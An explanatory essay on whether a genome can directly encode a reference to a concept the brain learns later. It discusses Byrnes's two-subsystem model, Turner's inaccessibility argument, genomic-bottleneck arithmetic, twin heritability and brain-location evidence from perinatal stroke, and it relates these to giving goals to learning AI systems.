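# Why a genome cannot directly encode a reference to a concept the brain learns later

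## Learned concepts and inborn drives

Humans and other animals are born with some reactions. A newborn baby cries when hungry and startles at a loud noise without being taught. But a child has to learn what a debt, a colleague or a funeral is. These are learned concepts, which are categories that form in the brain through experience and can afterwards be active in perception, memory, imagination or speech. Inborn reactions still become connected to learned concepts. People dread funerals, for example, and lose sleep over debts. Neuroscientists and philosophers of mind study how a genome, which is complete at conception, could bring about that connection. AI safety researchers study it too, because anyone who wants to give goals to a machine that learns its own concepts faces a similar difficulty.

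In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone, a former member of Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, imagines that the AI researcher Yann LeCun is listening and hears him botch an explanation of energy-based models, a family of mathematical models that is one of LeCun's favourite topics. The thought is enough to set off shame and a wish to hide. Marblestone's essay in the magazine *Asterisk* gives an everyday version, in which he makes a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires.

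In the podcast version, an imagined situation triggers the shame, without LeCun in the room or anyone frowning or raising their voice. The situation involves a scientist, a podcast and a kind of mathematical model, none of which existed for nearly all of the time in which the human genome evolved. Marblestone can see why a shame response would be useful, since an ancestor who angered important people in the tribe was in danger. It is much harder to see how the genome could have linked that response to this imagined situation.

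The anecdote assumes that shame is inborn, which someone who thinks shame comes from upbringing may dispute. Patel gives an example that avoids this objection. A man who is told that there is a spider on his back may well flinch, even though he has not seen one. Flinching is about as inborn as a reaction can be, but here it is triggered by a sentence in English, a language he had to learn.

### Neurons, concepts and learning

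A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells at contact points called synapses. When enough signals arrive together, the neuron fires, which means it sends a brief electrical pulse down a fibre to the next cells. Experience can strengthen or weaken synapses, and the usual view is that much of learning consists of these changes.

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and human perception, planning and language depend on it. The brainstem, the stalk between the brain and the spinal cord, controls breathing, heartbeat and many reflexes. The hypothalamus, a small region just above the brainstem, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones. The superior colliculus is part of the roof of the midbrain, the top of the brainstem. It receives signals from the eyes that haven't passed through the cortex, and turns the eyes and head towards whatever has just appeared.

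To say that a brain represents a concept is to say that a characteristic pattern of neural activity occurs when the person has that concept in mind. The most vivid evidence comes from people with severe epilepsy, in whom surgeons have placed electrodes for medical reasons. The review *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes a neuron in the medial temporal lobe, deep behind the temple, that fired at seven different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and at none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. Cells of this sort can also respond to a person's written name, or to the name in a synthetic voice. Researchers call them concept cells. They are a minority even among choosy neurons: in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026), 314 neurons each responded to exactly one of the pictures on show, and 86 of those responded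 to the matching written name too. (An experimenter can only show so many pictures, so a cell that looks silent may simply not have met its concept.)

Concept cells respond to what a person is attending to as well as to what they see. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 of these cells in twelve patients who were comparing pictures. Thirty-three of the cells fired at a picture of something else when the task required comparing it with the concept the cell normally responds to, but did not fire at that picture otherwise.

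Not every idea has a cell to itself. In *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects*, Varun Wadia and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of the visually responsive neurons they recorded in the ventral temporal cortex, an area for recognising objects, use a distributed code. Each cell's firing rate tracks how far an object lies along one direction in a space of visual features, so only the pattern across many cells identifies the object. The researchers then had patients close their eyes and imagine something they had seen earlier. Roughly 40 per cent of the neurons that had been active during viewing became active again, at about the same strength, Wadia told Michigan Public in *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026). In the shame case, then, imagining LeCun is a physical event in Marblestone's brain that plausibly shares some of its activity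 with seeing him, which gives a shame circuit something to respond to. A concept's address is the place in the brain where its activity occurs, and its code is the pattern that stands for it there.

Two kinds of learning recur in this subject. In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that whatever led to high reward becomes more likely. The rule that assigns the reward is the reward function. For example, a chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In supervised learning, the learner produces an output, receives a ground-truth signal specifying what the output should have been, and adjusts to shrink the difference. A program that labels photographs and then receives the correct labels learns this way. Brains seem to do something like both. Some dopamine neurons, for example, fire in close parallel with the reward prediction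 error, a quantity from reinforcement learning theory. In its simplest form, this is the reward received minus the reward the animal expected.

### A learner and its teacher

If reward trains the brain, something in the brain has to compute the reward. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, bases his account of the whole brain on this point. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), part of a series on the safety of brain-like AI, Byrnes argues that over 90 per cent of the human brain by volume at first emits signals no more useful to the body than random ones, and becomes useful only through learning. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex and the striatum (a deeper structure that helps to select actions), which together make up about 80 per cent of brain volume when defined broadly enough to include the hippocampus and the amygdala.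 It also includes the cerebellum, which adds roughly another 10 per cent. Over a lifetime, the Learning Subsystem builds a world model, the learned concepts and relations that the brain uses to predict and plan.

The rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth, and Byrnes calls it the Steering Subsystem. His post *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) compares its contents to the specific code in tax software that attaches a certain form if the customer lives in Texas. For example, it triggers goosebumps when the animal is cold. When the animal is underfed, it produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for finding food, and cuts back on fertility and growth. The Steering Subsystem has its own sensory systems, including the superior colliculus, and some of its circuits act without input from the cortex. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching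 bird and connects directly to one for running away. The Steering Subsystem also sends rewards and teaching signals upwards. These signals are Byrnes's main explanation for why a squirrel's cortex learns squirrel behavior and a human's learns human behavior, even though the two run fairly similar learning algorithms.

Byrnes distinguishes this claim from the doctrine of the blank slate. The genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring between areas and the rates at which different areas learn. Similarly, an artificial neural network may have an intricate architecture chosen by its designers, but it starts with random connection strengths and no knowledge. The Steering Subsystem can also change. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus changes when the animal keeps winning fights, and makes it more aggressive. But this is more like updating a count within a fixed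 rule than adjusting the millions of connections from which a world model could form.

Byrnes is confident that these regions learn from scratch mostly because he has assumed it for years and kept finding satisfying explanations of facts about brains and behaviour under that constraint. An outsider cannot easily check that track record. A more concrete argument starts from cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. If one algorithm handles vision, speech, movement and planning in adults, the differences must come largely from what each area has learned, since one learning algorithm can acquire very different skills from different inputs. This inference seems sound, but uniformity itself is less certain. The number of cortical layers varies, mostly between three and six, and one published map distinguishes 180 cortical areas. Byrnes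 treats these differences as different settings of a single algorithm and concedes that opinions differ. Newborns provide some further support. According to a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph that Byrnes cites, the cortex does not yet control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth. Infant studies are hard to interpret, though, and even a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

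Counts of cell types provide another kind of evidence. Marblestone reasons that a circuit that must form correctly without learning needs instructions like "this neuron connects to that one", and that the two neurons most likely carry them out by displaying different proteins that let them recognise each other. Hardwired regions should therefore contain many cell types, while learning regions can repeat a smaller number of types many times.

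Two atlases of the mouse brain fit that expectation. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) measured gene activity in about 4.4 million cell nuclei and sorted them into 4,998 clusters. Diversity was greatest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the lower parts of the brainstem. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) found 5,322 clusters, with the largest numbers in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. In that atlas, the cortex and closely related structures take up 4 to 15 times the volume of the other major structures but contain only a moderate number of clusters. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* reports that in humans, too, an especially varied population called "splatter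 neurons" is most abundant in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain.

Marblestone's essay also suggests that much of the brain's evolutionary innovation occurred in the steering regions. Yao and colleagues' results fit poorly with this. The hypothalamus and brainstem have many cell types that closely resemble one another, while the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum have fewer but far more distinct types. Yao and colleagues hypothesize that the survival circuits are ancient and have changed little, and that the regions for flexible behaviour diversified faster. This may not matter much for the present question, because the survival circuits are hardwired whatever their age. A larger gap in the evidence, which Marblestone acknowledges in the interview, is that a census of cell types does not show what the cells do or how they connect. A region that controls dozens of separate bodily functions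 might need dozens of cell types whether or not it helps train the cortex.

The division is a contested simplification. Byrnes names the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would reject it, because they think the cortex comes with innate modules. Concepts that appear very early in infancy are also some evidence against it. The division also resembles the "triune brain", a discredited 1960s theory that stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes keeps the two parts but drops the evolutionary story, because he thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. Marblestone is enthusiastic about the theory but still calls it "far from validated in its details".

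### What it would take to refer directly

On Byrnes's account, explicit goals such as getting out of debt arise from the interaction between inborn drives and learned concepts, rather than being built into the Steering Subsystem. In *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the genome cannot build a circuit that detects a certain thought and then issues a reward or a pang. Turner thinks the cortex probably learns from scratch, but adds that the conclusion could hold without that assumption.

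Turner's definition of the short cut is strict. Take death as the concept. The genome directly encodes a reference to death if it specifies a circuit that becomes active whenever death is on the person's mind and stays silent the rest of the time. More generally, for a concept X and a genetically specified circuit C:

*C fires at time t if and only if X is active in the person's thinking at time t.*

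Real neurons are noisy, so a sensible reading allows for occasional errors but not systematic ones. A genetically specified detector for long, thin, winding shapes may help its owner spot snakes, but it would systematically fail to detect thoughts about snakes. It would fire at a garden hose and stay silent while its owner read about cobras. Turner's list of thoughts for which the genome cannot specify a detector includes thoughts about one's family, seeking power and cheating on a partner, as well as the belief that somebody else has higher status. The last of these is close to Marblestone's case. A circuit that fired exactly when a person thought "someone above me disapproves" would immediately solve the LeCun puzzle.

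Genes are trivially responsible for all of this, since they help build the whole adult brain, including whatever neurons come to represent death or LeCun. Turner grants this and compares the genome to a programmer, who indirectly determines everything in a trained neural network by choosing the training algorithm and the data. The programmer still may not know which part of the network deals with trees, and could not have written code before training that reports when the network is "thinking" of one. Heritable differences in temperament don't require the genome to refer to learned concepts either. A gene variant that made the shame response more sensitive would make Marblestone feel worse about LeCun, and about many other embarrassments, without any part of the circuit referring to LeCun or to scientists.

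Connections that form through learning also fall outside the definition. Marblestone, following Byrnes, thinks the brain solves the problem with predictors, circuits that learn which thoughts tend to precede a given inborn reaction. If so, an adult may well have a circuit that fires at the thought of an admired scientist's disapproval and triggers shame. The genome would have specified the shame and the learning rule, and experience would have selected the neurons that link the thought to the shame.

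## The argument that a gene cannot point to a learned concept

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes gives a milder example of embarrassment than Marblestone's. Rita, an acquaintance, makes a remark about politics that seems to imply she thinks he is stupid. Byrnes is sure that people have an inborn drive to feel liked and admired. He points out that children crave admiration from a very young age, and that he would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do far more for him. So some circuit in his hypothalamus or brainstem presumably makes Rita's remark hurt. But his understanding of the remark is a pattern of activity in neurons that learned about Rita, politics and insinuation during his lifetime, and those neurons have no labels identifying what they represent.

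Turner's argument is meant to rule out the answer that the genome wires those neurons to the drive. That answer doesn't explain how the genome could specify the right neurons years before he met Rita. Learning the connection instead would require a ground-truth signal, and to supply one, some circuit would already have to detect when somebody has been insulting.

### The premises

Neither Turner nor Byrnes sets the argument out in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

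1. The genome fixes its wiring rules, and the circuits they produce, before the person has learned anything.
2. A learned concept forms afterwards. Its address and code depend on that person's experience and on accidents of development, so they differ between people.
3. A circuit can fire when and only when the concept is active only if it receives signals from the concept's address and responds to its code.
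4. The genome can give a circuit those connections and that sensitivity only if the address and code are predictable before learning.

Therefore, the genome cannot specify a circuit that fires when and only when the concept is active.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the argument depends mostly on the premise that addresses and codes vary unpredictably. Turner points out that even the broad area that handles language differs from person to person. Byrnes, commenting on a later dispute about Turner's essay, allows for more regularity. He thinks most people might keep their concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even within the same millimetre. But he finds it implausible that a genetic program wires up temporal-lobe neuron number 89,642 because that neuron is going to mean death. Some cultures may have two concepts of death where others have one,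 and small children have none. Anatomical regularities like the ones Byrnes allows for could weaken the premise if they were fine-grained enough.

The last premise can also be challenged, because a circuit might find the concept after learning. Commenters on Turner's essay suggested several ways this could happen. The brain could tie new concepts to bodily signals that older circuits already handle, a crude innate cue detector could train a better one early in life, or the genome could carry a few examples that the right concept has to match. In each case, experience completes the connection, so the result would not meet Turner's strict definition but would produce much the same behaviour. Turner doubted that even this would work for more abstract concepts. When asked for a proxy that would reliably attach to "someone is cheating me", Turner could not think of a plausible one.

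The difficulty depends a good deal on the concept. A baby can usually see, hear and smell its family members, so there are many cues for them, even though the genome cannot list their faces. Status also has some outward signs, but a sunk cost has almost none. People commit the sunk cost fallacy when they continue something because of what they have already spent on it, whether that is the price of a cinema ticket or ten years of a marriage. These cases have no visual feature in common. To hardcode the fallacy, the genome would need a circuit that detects the thought itself, and Turner had once implicitly assumed that such biases worked in something like this way.

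Death is Turner's main example. Nearly everybody fears death, but this doesn't refute the argument, because people could come to share that fear without an inborn detector for death. One reply in the discussion compared death to having your arm turn into a balloon animal. Evolution never prepared anyone for that, yet everyone would object because they can work out how it would affect the rest of their plans. Anyone who wants anything has a similar reason to avoid dying. Byrnes also doubts that humans have a hardwired fear of death.

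The argument can also be run in reverse. People react to learned concepts in ways that look inborn, and if learning from scratch makes that impossible, then perhaps the cortex doesn't learn from scratch. Byrnes admits in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that this is a possible answer, but rejects it because he thinks indirect solutions exist. Until someone shows that one of those solutions works in a real brain, the reversed argument still has some force.

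### Turner's trilemma and the odds

Because AI developers face the same obstacle, Turner's essay ends with a trilemma, three claims of which at least one must be true:

- Developers can overcome information inaccessibility, and the genome has already done so.
- The genome has overcome it, but by some method that developers cannot copy.
- The genome cannot directly address the vast majority of interesting human thoughts, concepts and other mental events.

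Turner argues that the genome cannot directly encode a reference to a learned concept. One commenter argued that it can, by a method that works on human brains but would fail on a superintelligent AI with very alien concepts. Another thought that the genome points to family, status and a few other concepts through rough proxies, but not to most of the rest. That mixed position seems the most natural, and Turner's phrase "vast majority" is consistent with it.

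In the original essay, Turner put the chance that evolution had found a fancier circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at under 4 per cent. After a conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, Turner raised the figure to about 8 per cent, but for the broader claim that the genome accesses several interesting mental events. In late August 2022 Turner lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of a 1950s debate about animal behaviour. Konrad Lorenz had attributed the pecking of newly hatched chicks to innate forces. Daniel Lehrman replied that research by Kuo traced the pecking back to movements the chick makes inside the egg, and that the word "innate" had only stopped people from looking. This is a fair warning against assuming inborn machinery too quickly. But pecking involves no learned concept, so the support is indirect, and it is a little surprising that the debate helped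 to more than halve the estimate. The figures are best read as a record of Turner's confidence.

### Why storage space is not the obstacle

Someone who hears that a genome cannot hold the address of a concept may picture an address too long to fit. It would fit easily. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review of the anatomy, the cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons on average. Picking one item out of *N* takes log₂ *N* yes-or-no choices, or bits:

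log₂(16,000,000,000) ≈ 33.9

Thirty-four bits would be enough to identify any neuron in the cortex. DNA has four letters, so each letter carries two bits, and 17 of the genome's three billion letters would be enough. If a concept occupied 10,000 neurons, identifying all of them would take 340,000 bits, or 170,000 letters, which is still less than a hundredth of one per cent of the genome.

The right 34 bits are different in every brain. A phone number has only about ten digits, but nobody can print a friend's number on a card before the phone company has assigned it. Brains also don't share a numbering scheme. The three counting studies in *The uniqueness of the human brain* gave ranges of 7.2 to 14.4 billion, 10 to 25 billion and 14.7 to 32 billion cortical neurons. The largest count in each study was at least twice the smallest, and a neuron numbered 20 billion would exist in some people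 but not in others.

There is a separate argument that really does concern storage, and people often run the two together. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, called the limit a "genomic bottleneck". Zador, a neuroscientist, starts from a brain of about 10¹¹ neurons with at least a thousand synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full list would take

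10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The human genome holds at most about one gigabyte, which is under 10¹⁰ bits. Zador estimates that it is too small by a factor of about a million, even if all of its DNA were used only to describe the brain.

The worm *C. elegans* helps to separate the two arguments. It has 302 neurons, and their wiring is largely the same across worms of an inbred strain. Its genome could carry about 200 million bits, while a table of which neurons connect to which needs at most 90,000. The genome therefore has plenty of room, and a gene's effect can depend on a particular neuron being there and doing its usual job. If a worm instead learned concepts and stored each one in whichever of its 302 neurons happened to be free, its genome would still have over two thousand times the room needed for a wiring table. But it could not contain the address of a concept, because nobody could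 predict which neuron would store it.

Zador concludes that since the human genome cannot list connections, it must contain rules for making them. Learning therefore need not supply everything the genome doesn't list. Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner on a theory of how people acquire values, argued that most of the brain must be learned from scratch because the genome has only about three billion base pairs. Another participant in the same exchange correctly objected that a program of a few gigabytes can produce far more than a few gigabytes of meaningful structure. For example, the single rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" will wire a grid of any size. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate, which is hard to reconcile with Pope's view. Deer mice of one species raised by foster mothers of another, for instance, still dig burrows like those of their biological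 parents.

Researchers can use artificial networks to measure how much ability a short set of rules can carry. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a task, then trained a much smaller "genomic" network to reproduce its connections. The small network receives the binary labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers used these approximate connection strengths to set the large network's starting connections, trained it a little more, and repeated the cycle. They then tested how well the large network performed with the connections the small one had generated, before any further training.

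| Task | Compression | Performance before further training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% correct, against about 98% for the fully trained network |
| Sorting colour pictures into ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% correct, against 89% |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | up to about 3,500-fold | close to that of the trained network |
| Making a simulated cheetah run (HalfCheetah) | 4.9-fold | close to that of the trained network |

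Guessing would score 10 per cent on either picture task. The digit network fell to that level when the researchers shuffled its generated connections, so the arrangement of the connections mattered. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the approach to recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves. On two tasks, the heavily compressed networks did as well as directly trained ones.

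These results show that compact recipes for capable networks exist, but not that natural selection could find them. In Shuvaev and colleagues' procedure, what the large network learns in one generation feeds into the "genome" of the next, and they acknowledge that real inheritance does not work that way.

When a network can recognise a handwritten 7 at "birth", the small network that generates its wiring has specified the entire route from the pixels to the output unit for 7. The concept is therefore inborn, so this is not a counterexample to Turner. Evolution could use this method for some categories that mattered to every ancestor, but it would be of no use for Rita. Better labels for neurons would not change that. Shuvaev and colleagues note that log₂ *N* binary tags can uniquely label *N* neurons, so 34 kinds of molecular tag, each present or absent, could in principle label every cell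 in an average cortex. The genome still could not identify which of those cells will come to represent death.

### When a concept is a pattern across many neurons

So far, we have assumed that the concept has its own neurons. Recordings by Wadia and colleagues suggest that object-recognition areas mostly use patterns spread across many cells instead. This would not make the problem much easier, because a short calculation shows that even a circuit that samples thousands of cells would pick up little of the pattern.

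Take *n* neurons that have counterparts in every brain, and describe a thought by how far each of them fires above or below its average rate. Scale this list of *n* numbers so that its length is 1. The result is a unit vector, **u**, and it is the concept's code. A genetically fixed circuit listens to the same neurons with weights **w**, also scaled to length 1, and its response is the overlap between the two:

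**w** · **u** = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

An overlap of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the circuit doesn't respond at all.

Now suppose that learning leaves **u** pointing in a random direction. The directions **u** and −**u** are equally likely, so the expected overlap is 0. To find the typical size of the overlap, turn the axes so that **w** lies along the first of them. The overlap is then simply *u*₁, the first entry of **u**. The squares of all *n* entries add up to 1 and no entry is special, so the average value of *u*₁² is 1/*n*. The standard deviation of the overlap is therefore

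1/√*n*, which is 0.01 for *n* = 10,000.

In about 95 people out of 100, the overlap would lie between −0.02 and 0.02. In half of all people, it would be negative, so thinking of death would slightly reduce the death detector's activity. The circuit would also respond about as strongly to unrelated concepts, such as dentistry or Tuesday. Adding neurons makes the match worse, since the overlap shrinks as *n* grows. Natural selection could not solve this even if many sets of weights arose. A gene tends to spread or disappear according to its average effect across the individuals who carry it, and under these assumptions, the average overlap is zero whatever the weights are.

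The calculation assumes that every direction is equally likely, independently in each brain. Real brains grow from similar genomes by similar rules and learn about a largely shared world, so their codes for death might have something in common. Suppose that each person's code consists of a shared direction multiplied by some number *c*, plus a random remainder. A circuit tuned to the shared direction would then have an average overlap of *c* with each person's code. With 10,000 neurons, even *c* = 0.1 would be ten times the random scatter, and selection could act on that overlap. The circuit might still fail Turner's test, because the codes for sleep, illness and absence could easily contain the same shared component. The argument works only if *c* is small, and finding out how large it is would require recordings from brains.

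### The objection from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks the conclusion is empirically false. In October 2022, he criticised shard theory, Pope and Turner's account of human values, which they built partly on the inaccessibility argument. In shard theory, values are learned rules of thumb, shaped by fairly simple inborn rewards and activated by particular situations.

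Miller first objects to the image of a genome that would have to scan a brain for the concept of death. He says genes never scan anything; they build a slightly different body and spread if that body does better. He adds that if the need to scan were a real obstacle, evolution could not have produced a spine or a retina either. This is a good objection to the image, but I doubt it applies to the premises. Genes that shape a spine and genes that shape the muscles around it belong to one developmental program, which puts the products of both in predictable places. The difficulty arises only when a genetically built part has to connect to something whose position depends on what the individual has learned. Pope replied along these lines, comparing the argument to using the facts of chemistry to limit what can be going on inside a cell.

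Miller's main evidence comes from twins. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that goes with genetic differences:

heritability = variance due to genetic differences ÷ total variance

Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins should come from the extra shared genes. The simplest estimate of heritability doubles the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If identical twins' political views correlated at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, heritability would be 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4.

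Miller cites a 2015 analysis that pooled 2,748 papers covering 17,804 traits and over 14 million twin pairs. The average heritability was 49 per cent, and growing up in the same family typically made a negligible difference. He puts the heritability of political values at around 40 per cent and also cites studies of religiosity, moral intuitions, sexual jealousy and vegetarianism, which are all attitudes to highly abstract, learned things. He also points out that heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. He would expect it to fall if genes only set up a few drives before birth and experience did the rest.

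Some geneticists think twin studies overestimate heritability. In *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of the method, says that twin models count interactions between genes and the shared family environment as heritability. This matters much less here than in other debates, because even if Miller's figures were halved, genes would still substantially influence abstract attitudes, and neither Turner nor Pope denies such an influence. Pope's own rough guess was that genetics explains about half the variance in a typical trait, including values.

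Turner replied that mathematical skill is heritable too. Ancestral humans did not do algebra, so evolution is very unlikely to have built a circuit for it. Genes could instead affect how fast or flexibly certain brain regions learn, including those that usually end up doing mathematics, or how neurons in those regions connect locally before learning begins. Turner expects similar explanations for the heritability of biases.

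Pope also pointed to differences in reward. Breeders have domesticated foxes by selection, which he takes as a sign that inborn reward circuits vary between individuals. A person who finds company a little more rewarding, or pain a little worse, will make different choices for decades and end up with different values. This also fits the rise in heritability with age. An artificial agent starts reinforcement learning by acting at random, whatever its reward function, and its behaviour reflects that function only as training goes on. Byrnes imagines a girl, Alice, whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her. As a sheltered child, she has never heard any. By adulthood, she has heard them and liked them, and her politics have moved closer to what her genes would predict.

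Byrnes acknowledges that he doesn't know what sort of reward function would make anyone receptive to authoritarianism. So for the more abstract items on Miller's list, the replies describe a kind of explanation without providing the actual one. This is still enough to answer Miller, because the replies only have to show that heritability is compatible with the inaccessibility argument.

The deeper problem with the objection is that heritability concerns differences between people, not how those differences arise. Genes give almost everyone two eyes, but since hardly anyone differs, there is little variation for genetic differences to explain. Similarly, if the genome contained a perfect death detector and everybody had the same one, it would contribute nothing to the heritability of fearing death. A trait can also be highly heritable when the brain could not have a dedicated circuit for it.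 Miller himself co-wrote a 2012 study of the heritability of talking and texting on smartphones. He also endorses what behaviour geneticists call their first law, that every human behavioural trait that varies and can be measured reliably is heritable to some degree. If that is right, power-seeking would be heritable whether or not a gene refers to power, so its heritability is not evidence that one does.

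Miller also cites brain-imaging research that finds genetic influence on structure and connections throughout the cortex, which he thinks contradicts the idea that the cortex starts out random. Byrnes and Pope reply that they meant only that the cortex's local details start out random.

### What would count as direct

A commenter on Turner's essay proposed a better test than heritability, which is to look for a genetic change that alters only one attitude. An example would be a gene whose only noticeable effect is to change how its carriers think about seeking power. The commenter argued that if such genes exist, the genome has fine control at the level of that concept, even if the mechanism is indirect. The hard part would be verifying that nothing else had changed.

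Miller reports that behavioural traits generally depend on many genes with tiny influences, and that each gene influences many traits, so isolated effects seem unlikely. Even a clean result would be hard to interpret. A variant that weakened the taste receptors for sugar might have no noticeable effect except that its carriers didn't like cake, but it would be strange to say that the gene refers to cake. An isolated effect on something with no characteristic taste, smell or look, such as sunk costs, would be much stronger evidence of reference, but I know of no example.

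Ngo objected to the wording of Turner's essay, which describes concepts as "inaccessible" to the genome. The same method of specifying something can seem roundabout to one person and direct to another, and Ngo said he found it hard to tell whether he disagreed with the view or only with the way Turner presented it. Another commenter made the point mathematically, treating the adult brain as the output of a function *f*(*g*, *e*) of a genome *g* and an environment *e*, and letting *h* pick out some property of that brain, such as an attitude to risk. One can then ask how much information *g* and *e* each carry about *h*(*f*(*g*, *e*)), or which of the two is easier to change to get a different result. Those questions have definite answers, unlike the question of whether *g* directly specifies the attitude, which can't be settled until someone says what kind of encoding is allowed.

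Such measures would show how much the genome matters, but, like heritability, they would not explain the mechanism, which Turner and Pope want to understand and perhaps copy. Turner answered Ngo by citing the definition of a circuit that fires when, and only when, the person is thinking of death. That definition is clear enough to argue about, and it is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Turner would call a learned link between shame and admired scientists indirect, however reliably it forms. Someone else could call this the genome's way of specifying the link without disagreeing with him about how the brain works.

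## Whether brain location and wiring can serve as an address

A genome might be able to specify a place in the brain instead of an unknown code. If everyone's cortex handles the same kind of thought in roughly the same spot, a gene could attach a reward to activity at that spot, whatever its pattern. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later founded Safe Superintelligence, suggested this in a November 2025 interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*).

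Sutskever finds it easy to see how evolution made people like certain smells, since the genome only has to connect dopamine neurons to a smell sensor. But people have no sensor for whether they are in good standing with others, so a large part of the brain has to work that out. Cortical neurons mostly send signals to their neighbours, so neurons that process speech together have to sit close together. This is why the cortex has regions, and most regions are in the same place from person to person. Sutskever suggests that evolution could therefore have hardcoded a location, like GPS coordinates, and made people care about whatever activates it.

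Sutskever thinks the idea is probably false. Some children have half of their brain surgically removed, and he says all their brain regions then end up in the remaining half, so the locations cannot be fixed. Patel had just raised a similar objection about people born blind. Other senses take over their visual cortex, but he would be surprised if these people didn't want to be liked.

Turner had developed the argument from blindness more fully in 2022. People born blind develop very different functional areas, so their concept of a person probably has a different position relative to them. A circuit that checked the usual position would miss it, yet blind people care about others. Turner concluded that such a circuit either isn't an important cause of caring about people or doesn't exist, and thought the second more likely. Both objections depend on how far brain functions move.

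### Where language goes after a stroke at birth

Language is a good test, because most adults rely mainly on the left hemisphere to understand sentences. In *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022) studied 15 people aged 9 to 26 in whom a stroke around birth had damaged the left-hemisphere areas normally used for this, and compared them with 12 healthy siblings. In the scanner, participants heard sentences such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" and pressed a button if the sentence was correct. To isolate the activity specific to understanding speech, the researchers subtracted the activity recorded while the same sentences played backwards.

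All 12 siblings relied mainly on the left hemisphere, while 14 of the 15 stroke participants relied mainly on the right. The exception had one of the two smallest strokes. The stroke participants judged 95 per cent of the sentences correctly, compared with 97 per cent for their siblings, and they did about as well on tests of complicated grammar.

Researchers record positions in millimetres on a standard brain, so Sutskever's coordinates are almost literal here. The siblings' strongest response in the temporal lobe was 51 mm to the left of the midline, 28 mm behind a reference point and 1 mm below it. In the stroke group, it was 45 mm to the right, 31 mm behind and 1 mm below. If we reflect one of these points across the midline, the distance between them is

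√[(51 − 45)² + (28 − 31)² + (1 − 1)²] ≈ 6.7 mm.

The match is looser in the frontal lobe, where the two groups' strongest responses are about 26 mm apart after the same reflection, though both are in the inferior frontal cortex. These are peaks in group averages, so they are only a rough guide to where any individual's response is strongest.

Language therefore moved to the mirror-image areas rather than to any area with room. Newport and colleagues conclude that it can develop in the frontal and temporal cortex of either hemisphere, but probably not elsewhere. Makin and Krakauer (2023) go further in *Against cortical reorganisation*. After reviewing the classic cases, they argue that no part of the cortex ever takes on a wholly new function, even in infancy. They point out that the right hemisphere already helps to process language in healthy people. Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues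 (2022), who scanned 39 children and 14 young adults, call what remains of this processing in the mature right hemisphere *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing* in their title.

These findings weaken Sutskever's rebuttal. The genome builds both hemispheres from largely the same instructions, so a gene that specified a location in the left hemisphere might well specify its mirror image in the right. A child who lost one hemisphere would then still have the matching location in the other.

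But the study also raises a different problem for the coordinates idea. The right-hemisphere areas that took over sentence processing normally process emotion in a speaker's voice, and the stroke participants used them for both. The two functions overlapped surprisingly little, less than when the researchers laid the siblings' left-hemisphere sentence map over their right-hemisphere emotion map. The functions had apparently divided up the space. A reward for activity at one exact point in this area might be triggered by an angry voice in one person and by grammar in another.

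### Social thinking with one hemisphere

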